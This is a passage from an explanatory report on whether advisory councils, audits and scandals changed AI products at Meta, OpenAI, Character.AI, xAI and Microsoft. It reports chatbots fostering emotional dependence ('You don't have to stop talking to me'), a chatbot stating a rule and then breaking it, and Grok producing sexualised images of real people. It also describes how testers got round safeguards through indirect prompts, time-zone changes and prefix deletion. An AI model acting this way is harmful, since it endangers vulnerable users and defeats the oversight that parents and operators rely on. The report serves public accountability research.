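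Meta did consult the Board about the next step, expanding Community Notes beyond the United States. In November 2025 the Board accepted Meta's request for advice, including on which countries to leave out. According to Digital Journal, Meta said it needed help with "establishing fundamental guiding principles". The Board recommended that Meta hold back the notes where they could themselves put users at risk, until it had shown it could manage the danger. In June 2026 Meta agreed to follow this recommendation in part.

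The Board gave this advice before Meta had expanded Community Notes, so it could still affect which countries get the programme, and when. But Meta had asked the Board only about the expansion, after deciding on its own to end fact-checking in the United States. The Board had also asked Meta to keep comparing the speed and accuracy of Community Notes with those of professional fact-checkers. At the end of 2025, Meta was still assessing whether that was feasible.

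### Meta's AI products

The Board says its job is to check Meta's decisions about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It can review a picture from Meta's image generator once somebody posts it, but not a private conversation with Meta's AI assistant, and it cannot review either product before launch. It can only make recommendations related to these products, such as the one about watermarks. In a discussion of chatbots for teenagers, its members had no more authority than other outside experts.

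The Board wants a larger role. In December 2025 it said it would pay more attention to how companies deploy AI products. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* reported that the Board had held "really preliminary" conversations with other companies, some of which had become interested because of problems with chatbots. In July 2026 the Board published a study, covered by Bell (2026), suggesting that leading AI models might be restricting free expression. But anyone can publish such a study, and developers don't have to reply to it within 60 days.

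Meta had so far declined to move forward with the Oversight Board's plan to work for other companies, according to an Engadget report summarised in GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*. Quartz (2026) reported that the Board told Engadget it was discussing its future role in AI governance with Meta and that the two had made no decisions.

Meta expanded the Board's remit to include decisions to disable whole accounts, where previously it had dealt mostly with single posts. The Board upheld Meta's decisions in the first two such cases but called for improvements. In one, it said the ban raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

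### Public reasons, paid for by Meta

The best argument for the Board is that it makes Meta explain itself. The Board's work on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", revealed that Meta had removed more posts over this word than over any other. Meta had treated the word as praise for terrorists whenever it appeared near the name of someone on its list of dangerous people. After Meta adopted most of the Board's advice, the daily number of posts that used the word and had over 50,000 views rose by 19.5%, according to the Board's data team.

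That comparison, between March to August 2024 and October 2024 to April 2025, is weaker than it looks because the second period includes the months after Meta broadly loosened its rules. News from the Middle East could also have changed how often people used the word. An earlier result is more convincing. After Meta agreed to allow a protest slogan against Iran's supreme leader, Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. New accounts therefore can't explain the rise, though the protests themselves may have affected it.

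Even a refusal is useful when it is public, because anyone can look up what the Board asked for, what Meta answered and how long Meta has been "assessing feasibility". Axon's second council published no recommendations that outsiders could check this way.

*The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025), an essay on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, argued that the Board appeared to be growing more tolerant of harmful and discriminatory speech. If so, Meta could follow more of the Board's rulings without changing much, because the two would disagree less.

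The Board also depends on Meta for money. Reuters (2026) put Meta's 2024 commitment at $30 million or more a year for three years, although the Board's annual report describes a single contribution of $30 million. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that in 2026 Meta cut the Board's funding significantly, signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and told members it might stop paying after that. Platformer's sources gave budget pressure and changing priorities as the reasons, and none said Meta was punishing the Board for its criticism. They also said Meta had been referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board.

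In May 2026 the Board announced that Meta had committed to fund it through 2028. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, co-chair Paolo Carozza praised Meta's leadership in supporting a body that scrutinises it. The Board did not disclose the amount, but techyes, citing Platformer, reported in *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* that it was $13 million and that Meta might still end its support afterwards. The trust prevents Meta from taking money back over a ruling it dislikes, but the Board must still persuade Meta to fund it after 2028.

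## Did expert councils and new safeguards change chatbots after users were harmed?

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI has much less power than Meta's Oversight Board, because OpenAI has not promised to follow any of its advice. OpenAI introduced the council in October 2025, seven weeks after a family sued the company over a teenager's suicide. In January 2026 the council unanimously opposed a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI shelved the plan in March, but engineering problems and objections from staff and investors probably mattered more than the council's opposition. The company has also added many safeguards for teenagers. When outsiders tested them in 2026, some worked but others rarely did, and ChatGPT was no better at directing teenagers in a crisis to professional help. Character.AI and Meta made blunter changes, barring under-18s from some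 kinds of chatbot.

### The lawsuits and the inquiry

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from southern California, took his own life in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In 2024, a Florida mother had sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, into an abusive relationship that led to his suicide, according to KPUG 1170's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*.

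In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, opened an inquiry into how chatbots could harm children and teenagers. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested and monitored their products. The regulator had not accused them of breaking the law, but their answers could lead it to do so.

OpenAI's own researchers had seen signs of trouble before the lawsuits. In March 2025, they and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a study of heavy users, which led to the idea of reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, reports that the researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small. OpenAI adopted the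 idea only months later, after reports that some users had been badly affected. Reviewers at other companies gave Ahlawat and colleagues similar accounts of problems they had found before a scandal.

### What the council can do

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and said it had been assembling a council of experts since earlier in the year. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said the council would advise on products, research and policy, but that the company "remains accountable for the choices we make". It repeated that it was responsible for its decisions when it introduced the council's members on 14 October in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025).

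The statement is reasonable, since a company shouldn't be able to blame its advisers for a bad product, but it also means that the council cannot stop OpenAI from releasing one. Neither announcement committed OpenAI to publish the council's advice or respond to it, whereas Meta must respond to its Oversight Board.

The council had eight members, from institutions such as Harvard Medical School, Stanford and Oxford (Becker's Behavioral Health, *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*). They knew a lot about technology and adolescent mental health. But *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* (Belanger, 2025) pointed out that none specialised in preventing suicide, even though a lawsuit about suicide had sent OpenAI "scrambling" to make ChatGPT safer. OpenAI also consulted a separate network of more than 250 physicians, including psychiatrists.

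Before the council formally existed, OpenAI asked some of its future members which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a child seemed to be in distress. OpenAI says their advice shaped the tone of the messages. They were consulted earlier than many in-house reviewers are, though the company had already decided to build the controls. The council also advised on Trusted Contact, which lets an adult choose someone for OpenAI to alert if the user may be in danger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* also credits the physicians' network and the American Psychological Association, so readers cannot tell what the council added.

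### Erotica for adults

Altman announced the erotic feature on X hours after OpenAI introduced its council. He wrote that the company would "treat adult users like adults". The feature, which became known as adult mode, was due in December 2025. Altman had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

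OpenAI postponed the launch of erotic chats from December to the first quarter of 2026. In January it briefed the council, whose members unanimously objected. They thought that the chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find ways to access them. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it would go ahead regardless.

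In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode again, this time without a new date. It said the feature was still coming but that it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Later that month it put the project on hold indefinitely, saying it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). OpenAI has not announced a cancellation. In September 2026 adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, as Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported from Brazil.

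### Why OpenAI shelved it

The age check was a serious obstacle. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour instead of asking everyone for identification. At one point the system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that error rate would give 12 million of them access to erotic chats, though not all would look for any. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no age check is foolproof. It could have made the check stricter, but that would have mistaken more of the new feature's adult customers for children.

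Engineers also had trouble with the content. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sex, and when it retrained them on sexual material, they also produced scenarios involving incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Some employees asked how the product fit OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity. According to Financial Times reporting that The Next Web drew on, investors wondered why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". OpenAI had just listed the lawsuits over users' deaths among the main risks to its business. It was also cutting side projects, and closed its video app, Sora, the same week.

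The council gets little credit for the decision to stop work on adult mode if the test is whether OpenAI consulted it first. OpenAI worked on the feature for about two months after the council objected, and stopped when it looked difficult to build and bad for business. I think the company would probably have dropped or at least delayed it without the council.

The council may still have influenced how OpenAI dropped it. The questions about emotional attachment that OpenAI now says it must research first resemble those the council raised in January. The press also reported the "sexy suicide coach" remark in March, while the company was still promising to launch, which can't have reassured the investors who were worried about its reputation. If so, the council's advice had more effect after it leaked than in the meeting, much as Axon's board had more effect by resigning than by voting.

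### New safeguards for teenagers

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can turn off features such as memory, block ChatGPT at certain hours, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of a crisis. The teenager has to agree to the link and can undo it at any time.

In January 2026 OpenAI said it would use software to predict users' ages and automatically give children a version of its chatbot for under-18s. The prediction is based on a user's stated age, how old the account is, when they use the chatbot and what they talk about. Adults misclassified as children can verify their age through an outside company.

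OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes it as having stronger built-in protections. It is a set of settings, filters and prompts that OpenAI turns on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds, not a separate model. Parents could now set Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. OpenAI also promised to alert parents to signs of an eating disorder. It pointed to new rules for conversations with under-18s, which forbid its models to claim feelings or consciousness, or to encourage emotional dependence.

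After an announcement like this, OpenAI still had to ship each feature. The alerts about eating disorders, for example, did not start until 10 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI announced them. Even after a feature shipped, it could fail to do what parents expected.

### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media, a US group that rates media and technology for families, happened to test ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts just before the August launch. Its Youth AI Safety Institute then ran the same prompts on the new version from 25 August to 28 September, for a total of more than 4,000. This is one of very few before-and-after tests of an AI company's safety reform. Based on the results, published in the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, the group rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe for them.

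| Safeguard | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| Refusing sexual and romantic role-play | Refused explicit requests, both before and after the launch |
| Refusing violent role-play | Sometimes stated the rule, then played the scene anyway |
| Alerts to parents | Four in weeks of testing, and none from more than a dozen new accounts |
| Study Hours | A teenager could leave by deleting a short prefix from a message |
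| Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is closed | Worked unless the teenager changed the device's time zone |
| Reminders to take a break | Two in nearly 2,000 prompts |
| Moving children from adult accounts to the teen version | Did not happen in seven days, even when testers said they were 13 |

The two break reminders had developed well beyond the suggestion OpenAI's researchers made in 2025, but both appeared in single conversations of more than 150 messages. Testers who sent almost 400 prompts across several chats in three hours never saw one. A teenager who keeps starting new chats could therefore spend an evening on ChatGPT without a reminder.

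The most important part of the test concerned mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a referral to a hotline, a professional or some other medical help. The testers ran these prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

| Share of responses that... | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
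| Suggested a specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT missed 23% of the referrals before the launch and more than one in four after it, and the institute emphasises the second figure. The difference of three percentage points is about six responses out of 201, which could easily be chance. The number of responses naming a hotline fell by about 20, which is harder to dismiss, and the change varied widely by topic. The share naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, where a hotline matters most, but rose from 4% to 58% on drugs and alcohol.

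The clinicians thought the substance of many answers was good, and in some areas better than in July. For instance, ChatGPT refused to help a 13-year-old with an eating disorder hide her behaviour from her mother, and correctly warned her that her symptoms were dangerous. The answers were about half as long as before but harder to read, at roughly a tenth-grade level instead of an eighth-grade one.

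ChatGPT also asked fewer questions in response to the crisis prompts. Before the launch, nearly all its responses contained one, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13% did. Critics had often accused chatbots of asking questions to keep people talking, so OpenAI may have been trying to fix that. If so, it removed some useful questions along with the manipulative ones. ChatGPT still invited users in distress to keep chatting.

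Homework is the clearest case where OpenAI shipped a safeguard that did not produce the promised result. When testers asked ChatGPT to do an assignment, it showed a new reminder suggesting the tutoring mode in 91% of attempts, but it did the homework in all 80 attempts. Before the launch, it did the homework in about 80% of attempts.

The rules against acting like a friend made little difference either. ChatGPT answered 168 prompts about relationships and growing up mostly as it had before, sometimes nearly word for word. When a tester said that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to the chatbot, it replied both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me." *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Robbie Torney, who runs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, as saying that the new version "isn't actually acting that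 differently" from the old one. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that OpenAI was meanwhile letting teenagers make the chatbot's style friendlier and warmer.

The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with ChatGPT for Teens. Giving the same prompts to adult accounts in both periods would have helped, because a change that appeared there too would probably have come from the model. The test is therefore better evidence of what teenagers got in September than of what the launch caused. This problem matters less where almost nothing changed, as with the friendly talk, unless a change in the model cancelled out an improvement.

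Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT a moderate risk for teenagers in mid-2025, a high risk that October and an unacceptable risk a year later. But the group made its tests tougher in the meantime, and it warns against using its last two assessments to measure change in the product.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI said that the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work. Alerts can reach a parent only after the parent's and teenager's accounts have been linked for about three hours, and OpenAI's best objection was that many of the tests had finished before then. The institute found that this was true of some of its new accounts but did not say how many. None of the accounts produced an alert, including those linked for long enough, although the testers had explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour.

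The four alerts that arrived came from accounts with a long history of such conversations. The institute infers that the system responds to a pattern over time and can miss a teenager's first disclosure, however serious, but four alerts are too few to be sure. The two alerts before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch came within an hour. Neither of the later alerts showed the parent when the conversation had taken place.

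OpenAI told Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*) that its age-prediction software can take up to two weeks to estimate a user's age and deliberately relies on more than what the user says. The institute's test lasted seven days, so it cannot show that the software would have failed eventually, but it does show that a 13-year-old who lies about their age can spend at least a week in the adult version. OpenAI says it gives such users some extra protection while it estimates their age, but the testers saw no sign of it.

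OpenAI also said that its own, much larger data showed ChatGPT displaying hotlines to under-18s more often during the period, not less. Both findings could be right. Real teenagers don't ask the questions on the institute's list in the same proportions, and a rise in conversations about drugs, for example, would push OpenAI's figure up. But outsiders can't check, because the company has not published data on how well each safeguard works. OpenAI also said it had always meant teenagers to be able to leave Study Hours. Its help page described the feature accurately, but a parent who had read only the announcement could reasonably have expected that teenagers couldn't leave.

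Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it tests, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) noted. If anything, this funding makes its harsh verdict more credible. The test led to one small change right away, when OpenAI read a draft and added the three-hour requirement to its help page, so parents can at least find out that the alerts don't start immediately.

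### Were newer models safer?

ChatGPT's answers also change when OpenAI replaces the model behind it. On the day OpenAI introduced its council, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published *The Illusion of AI Safety*, which compared two of these models. The group sent 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-4o, notorious for an overly flattering update, and to its successor, GPT-5. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of the prompts and GPT-4o to 52. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 also encouraged the user to continue in 99% of its responses.

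MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) reported that CCDH blamed a new approach called "safe completion". Earlier models tended to refuse dangerous requests. GPT-5 is meant to give as much help as is safe, which is useful to a worried parent asking about self-harm but creates more chances for a harmful answer.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI itself decided what counted as satisfactory, but the MIT lab that had worked on the study of heavy users also found that the new model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises.

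CCDH counted harmful answers to single prompts, whereas the MIT lab looked at how the model behaved in conversations with someone in distress, so their results conflict less than they seem to. A model can become better at recognising distress and also more willing to answer a dangerous question. CCDH's comparison is also old and may not cover OpenAI's October update. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that CCDH's chief executive was still citing it to the New York City Council in October 2026. OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 by then. In the institute's tests that autumn, ChatGPT generally refused to give instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The prompts were different, so this does not prove an improvement, but it suggests that the biggest remaining problem is getting teenagers to someone who can help.

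### Character.AI and Meta

Character.AI changed its product more than OpenAI did. After the lawsuits, it first tried safeguards, including a separate model for teenagers and weekly reports for parents. On 29 October 2025, it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then ended them by 25 November, offering tools for making stories and videos instead.

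Character.AI gave up something its young users plainly wanted, though it said under-18s were fewer than a tenth of its users. It cited press reports and questions from regulators as reasons for the decision. The day before, two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company announced a new non-profit safety laboratory along with the change, but the lawsuits and the threat of regulation are enough to explain the decision.

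Meta's case began with a failure of internal review. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of the company's guidelines that allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the guidelines. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

Two weeks later Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers or have romantic conversations with them, and would limit which AI characters teenagers could use. In October it promised to let parents block the characters. In January 2026, before those controls were ready, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until it had a new version. Meta was about to go on trial in New Mexico over children's safety on its platforms, which may explain the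 timing.

Closing a feature is much easier to get right and to check than making it safer, though it is cruder and also takes the feature away from teenagers who used it harmlessly. ChatGPT has to identify that a user is a child, detect that the child is in danger and then respond well, and the institute found failures at each of these steps. Once Character.AI had closed its chats to under-18s, it only had to get the child's age right, which is still difficult, as OpenAI's trouble with adult mode showed.

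Meta left its general AI assistant open to teenagers, so it still relies on the chatbot's behaviour to protect them. In November 2025, three months after the Reuters story, Common Sense Media tested Meta AI alongside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using teenagers' accounts. Its report, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), found that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm. Common Sense Media still judged all four unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support, because they missed signs of conditions such as anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis.

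## Do products test better after a public scandal?

The test of ChatGPT for Teens had no comparison group, but an audit of face-analysis software came closer to having one. In 2018, researchers named three companies and published their software's error rates. All three improved their software sharply within months, while two companies outside the original audit were still selling software with large errors. Other products have a more mixed record. Microsoft rebuilt Recall, a Windows feature, after security researchers showed how to steal its data, and the most important repairs have largely held. xAI made a series of promises about its chatbot Grok, but the chatbot failed in new ways, and reporters could still get sexualised pictures of real people from it after the company announced limits.

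### The Gender Shades audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii sold the programs, and Megvii's was called Face++. This task is different from face recognition, which identifies the person, though companies often sell the two together.

Two existing collections of test photographs were mostly of light-skinned people (80% of one and 86% of the other), so a program could score well on them and still fail on dark skin. *Gender Shades* used a new set of photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The researchers chose parliaments with many women, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale. Women made up 45% of the set, and 46% of the people had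 one of the three darkest skin types. Official portraits are an easy test because people face the camera and hold still, so the programs probably make more errors on ordinary snapshots.

In spring 2017 Microsoft's program identified people's gender correctly 94% of the time, Face++ 90% and IBM's 88%. Microsoft's program made no mistakes with lighter-skinned men but misclassified one in five darker-skinned women, and the other two misclassified more than one in three. The gap in accuracy was just as clear among South African members of parliament alone, whose portraits were about as sharp as the European ones, so poorer photographs from the African parliaments are unlikely to explain it.

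The researchers sent their findings to the companies in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test that August and added Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company. The table gives the percentage of people each program misjudged, in 2017 and then in 2018:

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
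|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 → 1.5 | 6.0 → 0.3 | 1.7 → 0.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 → 4.1 | 0.7 → 1.3 | 6.0 → 1.0 | 0.8 → 0.5 |
| IBM | 34.7 → 17.0 | 12.0 → 0.6 | 7.1 → 2.4 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Amazon | Not tested → 31.4 | Not tested → 1.3 | Not tested → 7.1 | Not tested → 0.0 |
| Kairos | Not tested → 22.5 | Not tested → 1.3 | Not tested → 6.4 | Not tested → 0.0 |

Microsoft's program went from misclassifying about 56 of the 271 darker-skinned women to misclassifying about four. IBM's still misclassified one in six. All three companies also reduced their overall error rates, so they had not made the programs fairer by making them worse for everyone else.

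The researchers had not shared the test set with any company, so the companies probably did not simply train their programs on it. IBM ran its own copy of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. But IBM counted only the answers that its program gave with at least 99% confidence. Both figures may be correct, but a customer who used every answer would have had an error rate much closer to 17%.

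### How much credit the audit deserves

IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they released their new versions, and the products improved most for the group that the audit had singled out. The timing is also consistent with the audit having prompted the updates. IBM released its update 66 days after receiving the findings, and the other two companies took about six months. IBM's update came so soon that it may already have been under way, but the audit at least gave the company a strong reason to hurry.

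The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than the table suggests, because nobody had run this test on their programs in 2017. If Amazon's program then had an error rate of 50% for darker-skinned women, no better than chance, it improved by 19 percentage points by August 2018, slightly more than IBM's did, even though the audit had not named Amazon. If its error rate was already 31%, it did not improve at all. As Raji and Buolamwini say, the follow-up cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

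The companies also differed in other ways. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because its founder had responded publicly to the original audit. Kairos had therefore faced some of the same pressure as the audited companies. With only three companies in one group and two in the other, a single unusual company could change the result.

Still, the whole improvement is hard to explain without the audit. If better methods or training data had been spreading through the industry anyway, they should have reached Amazon, which had as much money and talent as IBM or Microsoft. Yet in August 2018 Amazon's program performed about as badly on darker-skinned women as IBM's had more than a year earlier.

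New procedures explain less of the improvement. IBM published principles for trustworthy AI in May 2018, three months after it released its improved program. Microsoft announced an ethics committee in March, before its update, so the committee could have helped. But both companies' announcements of the updates stressed broader training data, which engineers can collect without a committee once they know which faces are missing.

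The companies fixed the problem the audit had measured, but face recognition still had others. In 2019 a US government agency tested 189 algorithms from across the industry on a different task, checking whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. The search for better data also led IBM to assemble a more varied collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. Giving the police an accurate program can still be a bad idea, so the later moratoria on police use mattered even for companies whose error rates had fallen.

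### Grok's promises in 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users in public on the social network X, so outsiders notice its failures quickly. On 14 May 2025 it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that someone had bypassed the company's review process and changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation.

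The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and have staff monitor Grok's replies around the clock.

Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a software update that had restored old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The update was live for 16 hours.

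xAI had kept its promise to publish the prompts, and this helped outsiders. Reporters could see that the company had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that it deleted this line during the outcry. But xAI located the main fault in a separate piece of code, so even a careful reader of the published prompt might not have predicted what happened. The other two reforms achieved less. Either nobody reviewed the July update properly or the reviewers approved it, and whatever monitoring the company had in place, the fault lasted most of a day.

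### The sexualised images

The January 2026 scandal was much larger, and this time a product feature caused it. Grok's image generator had a "spicy mode" for adult content (Fortune, 2026), and in late December Grok began granting large numbers of requests to alter photographs other people had posted. Over nine days it posted more than 4.4 million images. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women.

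xAI first made image generation in replies on X a feature for paying subscribers, on 9 January. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still made pictures for free. NBC News found that Grok's public replies had largely stopped producing sexualised images of identifiable people. But the chatbot went on undressing people in the app and in a private tab on X, neither of which required payment.

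On 14 January the company said it had taken technical measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). That account replies publicly on X, so the statement, read literally, did not cover the app.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters then tested Grok on photographs of themselves and each other, using made-up stories in which the person pictured had not consented. According to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carried the same investigation, Grok produced a sexualised image in response to 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had told Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 that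 they would use the picture to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts.

Grok's compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, which could be chance with so few prompts. The first round also began on the day of the announcement, so some of its prompts may have come before the new measures. The second round came entirely after them, and Grok still complied two times out of three. The reporters put identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time, so other companies evidently knew how to prevent this.

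AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok from 19 January and found that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, adds that users could get around the restrictions through Grok's website. The conversations are evidence of what people used Grok for, but they don't measure how often it refused, and some of the pictures may have shown fictional adults. When Desmarais's outlet, Euronews, asked Grok for a sexual image the next day, it refused.

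In April NBC News found dozens of sexualised images and videos of real women that people had posted on X over the previous month. A manual search will miss many examples, but this still suggests that people were posting far fewer than in January, at least in public. In June WIRED found more on Grok's own website, including some of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) ("Grok creates sexualised deepfakes despite xAI's promises") explains that users had learned to describe a scene indirectly instead of asking for it outright. The companies removed the images after WIRED asked about them, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

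The January improvement should not be credited to public anger alone. Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily banned Grok, and regulators in Britain, Canada and the European Union opened investigations that month. In June Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that Grok deepfakes had broken the country's privacy law (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). By then SpaceX had told prospective investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, some of them about Grok.

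Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November. Virginia argues that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", meant to attract users to a lagging product (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). It also alleges that the January promises misled the public, since the standalone app and website still made the images.

The lawsuit quotes Grok's published prompts, which allegedly told it to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. The promise to publish the prompts had not led xAI to write safer ones, but a prosecutor could now use them as evidence. According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), the state sued Musk personally as well around 1 December, alleging that Grok had made sexual images of real children in New Mexico and that the companies had ignored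 warnings from staff.

The AI company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that such images are abhorrent and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. It has also brought at least three lawsuits against users. Abusers do change tactics, but the reporters in January got their images by asking directly, even though they said that the person objected.

### Microsoft Recall

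Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a selling point of a new range of Windows laptops. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds and lets the user search everything that has appeared on the screen. Before the laptops went on sale, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that a test version kept the text from these screenshots in an unencrypted database, which malware could copy while the user was logged in. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a free tool that copied the database.

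On 7 June Microsoft promised to change the design. Six days later it pulled Recall from the launch, which was due on 18 June. Volunteer testers got a new version in November, and Microsoft released it to the public in April 2025:

| | As announced in May 2024 | As released in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting | On | Off until the user turns it on |
| Opening the screenshots | No extra check once the user had logged in | Windows Hello (face, fingerprint or PIN) |
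| Storage | Database that malware could read | Encrypted, and opened only in a protected part of memory |
| Passwords and card numbers | Saved | A filter tries to leave them out |
| Removal | The user could only switch it off | The user can uninstall it |

Microsoft had adopted a procedural reform just before this scandal. On 3 May 2024, after a government review board criticised the company's security, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Microsoft announced Recall 17 days later. After the outcry, its own specialists and an outside firm spent months reviewing and attacking the new design, and their work probably helped it turn out well. But Microsoft ordered that work after outsiders had already found the security hole.

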